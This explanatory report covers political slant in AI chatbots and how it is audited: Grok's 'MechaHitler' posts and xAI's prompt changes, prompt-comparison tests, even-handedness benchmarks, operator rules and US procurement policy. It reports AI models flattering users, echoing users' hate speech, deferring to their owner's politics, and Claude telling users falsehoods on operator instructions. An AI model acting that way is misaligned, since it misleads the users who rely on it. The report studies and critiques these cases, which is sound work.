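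On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jewish surnames. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction that day, and by the afternoon Grok had stopped posting text replies, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

xAI's apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames a different set of instructions. It says that an update late on July 7 accidentally brought back some old ones, which were live for 16 hours. By testing the prompt with parts removed, xAI traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led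 Grok to reinforce whatever leanings a user had already expressed, including hate speech. The operator had in effect told its chatbot to give in to its users.

xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, but the line about offending people does not appear in the published history, according to Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Someone who relied on that history would have missed an instruction that xAI itself considered a main cause. Willison, a software developer, recommends that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

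Also that month, when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the newly released Grok 4 first looked up Musk's posts on the subject. AFP found that it did this only for certain questions, and Grok replied that its instructions did not require it. The model may have learned that Musk owned it and based its answers on his views. On July 15, xAI instructed it to give its "own reasoned perspective" when asked about such preferences, according to Willison (2025).

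### The New York Times test of 41 questions

The New York Times tested how much of Grok's shift came from its prompts. Reporters used Grok's API, the interface that gives other software access to the model, to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

By July 11, xAI's prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The shift was clearest on questions about government and the economy. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the May 16 prompt but named the left with the July 6 prompt. A version of Grok for businesses, which did not have xAI's editorial instructions,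 gave more neutral answers.

On social questions, however, The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion, while heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that it moved further left. In both accounts, general instructions to distrust the media did not move every answer in the direction Musk wanted.

Comparing prompts this way separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of later changes to the model. But the reporters could test only the prompts they had, so the results don't cover hidden instructions or changes in what Grok found when it searched X.

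Musk also objected when Grok called misinformation and disinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

People noticed the May and July episodes because Grok's replies were public and either off topic or shocking. The gradual shift to the right was harder to see, and a newspaper needed access to old prompts to measure it. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often companies make subtler changes, which users may barely notice, as in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

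### Similar cases at other developers

No other major developer has an equally well-documented case of redirecting a chatbot toward its owner's politics, but other companies' changes have also had unintended effects. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where that made no sense. Google then stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, and began withdrawing it within days.

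In 2024 Anthropic openly redirected a model as a demonstration. It found the activations in Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened them. When asked how to spend $10, the resulting chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

In China, rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should not. In samples from the two lists, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and at most 5% of the second, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything.

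Such rules may explain why DeepSeek defended China's positions on Tibet and the South China Sea however Alali and colleagues worded the question, although Chinese training text could have the same effect. Other developers can remove these limits because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a modified DeepSeek model, which it had trained to answer the questions the original avoided.

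### What operators may tell a model to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describe how much each company wants other businesses to be able to steer its models. Each company also has a usage policy, which binds the customer rather than the model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An operator may ask for | A persona, or an explicit point of view | A persona, a narrower range of topics, or one-sided arguments, as in a tool for debate practice |
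| The model should refuse | Political persuasion that exploits the traits of particular people or groups | Deceiving or manipulating users against their interests, or denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely asks |
| Default on contested politics | An objective point of view | Balanced information in neutral terms, without volunteering opinions |
| Usage policy on campaigns (2025) | No political campaigning or lobbying | No deceptive campaigning and no targeting of voters |

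The two kinds of rules can lead to different results. Under the *Model Spec*, a model may write general persuasive political material, so it could argue for the tram line. But a campaign that used the model to text voters would break OpenAI's usage policy. The model has no rule against writing the messages, so OpenAI would have to notice the violation.

Under Anthropic's constitution, arguing a side does not count as lying when the context makes clear that this is the task, so an openly partisan chatbot could comply. A chatbot that posed as a neutral voter guide while working for a campaign would deceive the people relying on it. Cases in between are harder, such as an adviser that states only true facts but leaves out the ones that hurt its client.

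xAI's published prompts are a different kind of document, because they are xAI's own instructions for Grok rather than rules for other operators. In May 2025 they told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. After the July posts, xAI told it to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X, according to The Decoder. OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to hold back on contested politics by default, whereas xAI encouraged Grok to reach its own conclusions.

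These documents describe how companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 told users falsehoods on an operator's instructions, though the constitution's rule against deceiving users seems to forbid this.

### How developers test even-handedness

Developers often test for political bias with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite sides. For example, a tester might ask for an essay on why a city should build a tram line and another on why it should not. The tester then uses a second model to check whether the two essays are equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

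Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The score is the share of pairs that the grader considered even-handed:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four scores are too close to mean much, especially since one of Anthropic's own models did the grading. Anthropic also counted how often replies acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused. A model that refuses both requests in a pair treats the two sides equally but helps neither.

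The main objection to such tests is that most measure whether a model will argue both sides on request, not whether its advice is slanted. Pradhan and colleagues found that models that all argued either side on request still differed in the advice they gave, and a high score on paired essays wouldn't reveal those differences.

OpenAI's test from October 2025 comes closer to ordinary use. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader checks the answers for several kinds of bias, including stating political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully. OpenAI estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed political bias.

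That figure sounds smaller than it is, because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% of replies are political, roughly the share that Free Systems found for Claude conversations, then:

Share of political replies with bias = 0.01% ÷ 0.5% = 2%

OpenAI's estimate would therefore be consistent with bias in up to about one political reply in 50. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and grader.

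### US rules for models the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires LLMs bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order therefore permits a slant that the developer discloses. It also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, without handing over the model's parameters. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

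The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The requirement now applies through the terms of individual contracts. It doesn't cover what companies offer the public, although a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it forbids, so critics can reasonably ask whether the government would apply the order equally to a slant it liked. Vice President JD Vance was still pressing the issue in a speech on December 1, 2026, when he complained about AI developers pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance overlooked Musk, the one owner caught doing this.

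### Published prompts and outside audits

When a system prompt is published, readers can see exactly what the operator asked for and can spot an instruction before it has affected many people. But few companies publish their prompts in full. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose those used in their own chatbots. Anthropic published Claude's prompts without the descriptions of its tools, and xAI began publishing Grok's only after the May incident.

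Even a chatbot's complete prompt does not show slant that comes from training, web searches or a user's stored memories. An audit, in which testers question the chatbot and measure its answers, can detect slant from any of these sources but may not show where it came from.

In an audit on October 21, before the 2026 midterms, the design studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked each question three times through the companies' APIs, with web search on, and required a single name as the answer. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time.

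These percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) counts 313 from GPT and 375 from Grok. The difference between the models is still very large when refusals are included. Of 1,437 answers from each model, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%.

To find the cause, Parikh then turned off web search in 30 races and gave the chatbots the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean comes from its training and Grok's from what it searches for and finds. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, with search on, Grok's results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of answers. Parikh's conclusion is plausible, but the test changed two things at once, because the original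 questions had not named the candidates.

Another possible cause is hidden text. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or roughly 900 words, that the researchers had not written and could not remove. Nobody outside xAI knows what the extra tokens contain. They may be harmless, but they complicate any experiment in which researchers assume they control Grok's whole system prompt.

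OpenAI replied that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which it called "objective by default". The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the same question, though Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts. An audit of an API can therefore exaggerate what ordinary users encounter. It can also miss slant that depends on the user, which is why the Algorithms+Elections Project ran its questions in people's own ChatGPT accounts.

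Detecting a small change takes many answers. Suppose that an auditor records the share of answers that favor one side before a possible change (p₁) and after it (p₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, the auditor needs about this many answers each time:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 380 answers before and 380 after, and detecting a smaller shift, from 50% to 52%, takes about 9,800 each time.

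The auditor also needs answers from before the change, which means questioning chatbots regularly rather than waiting for a scandal. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) showed that this is feasible by querying 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, using a survey of more than 12,000 questions. An audit on that scale could detect a shift of a few percentage points that no individual user would notice, and the developer's published prompts could then help explain the shift.
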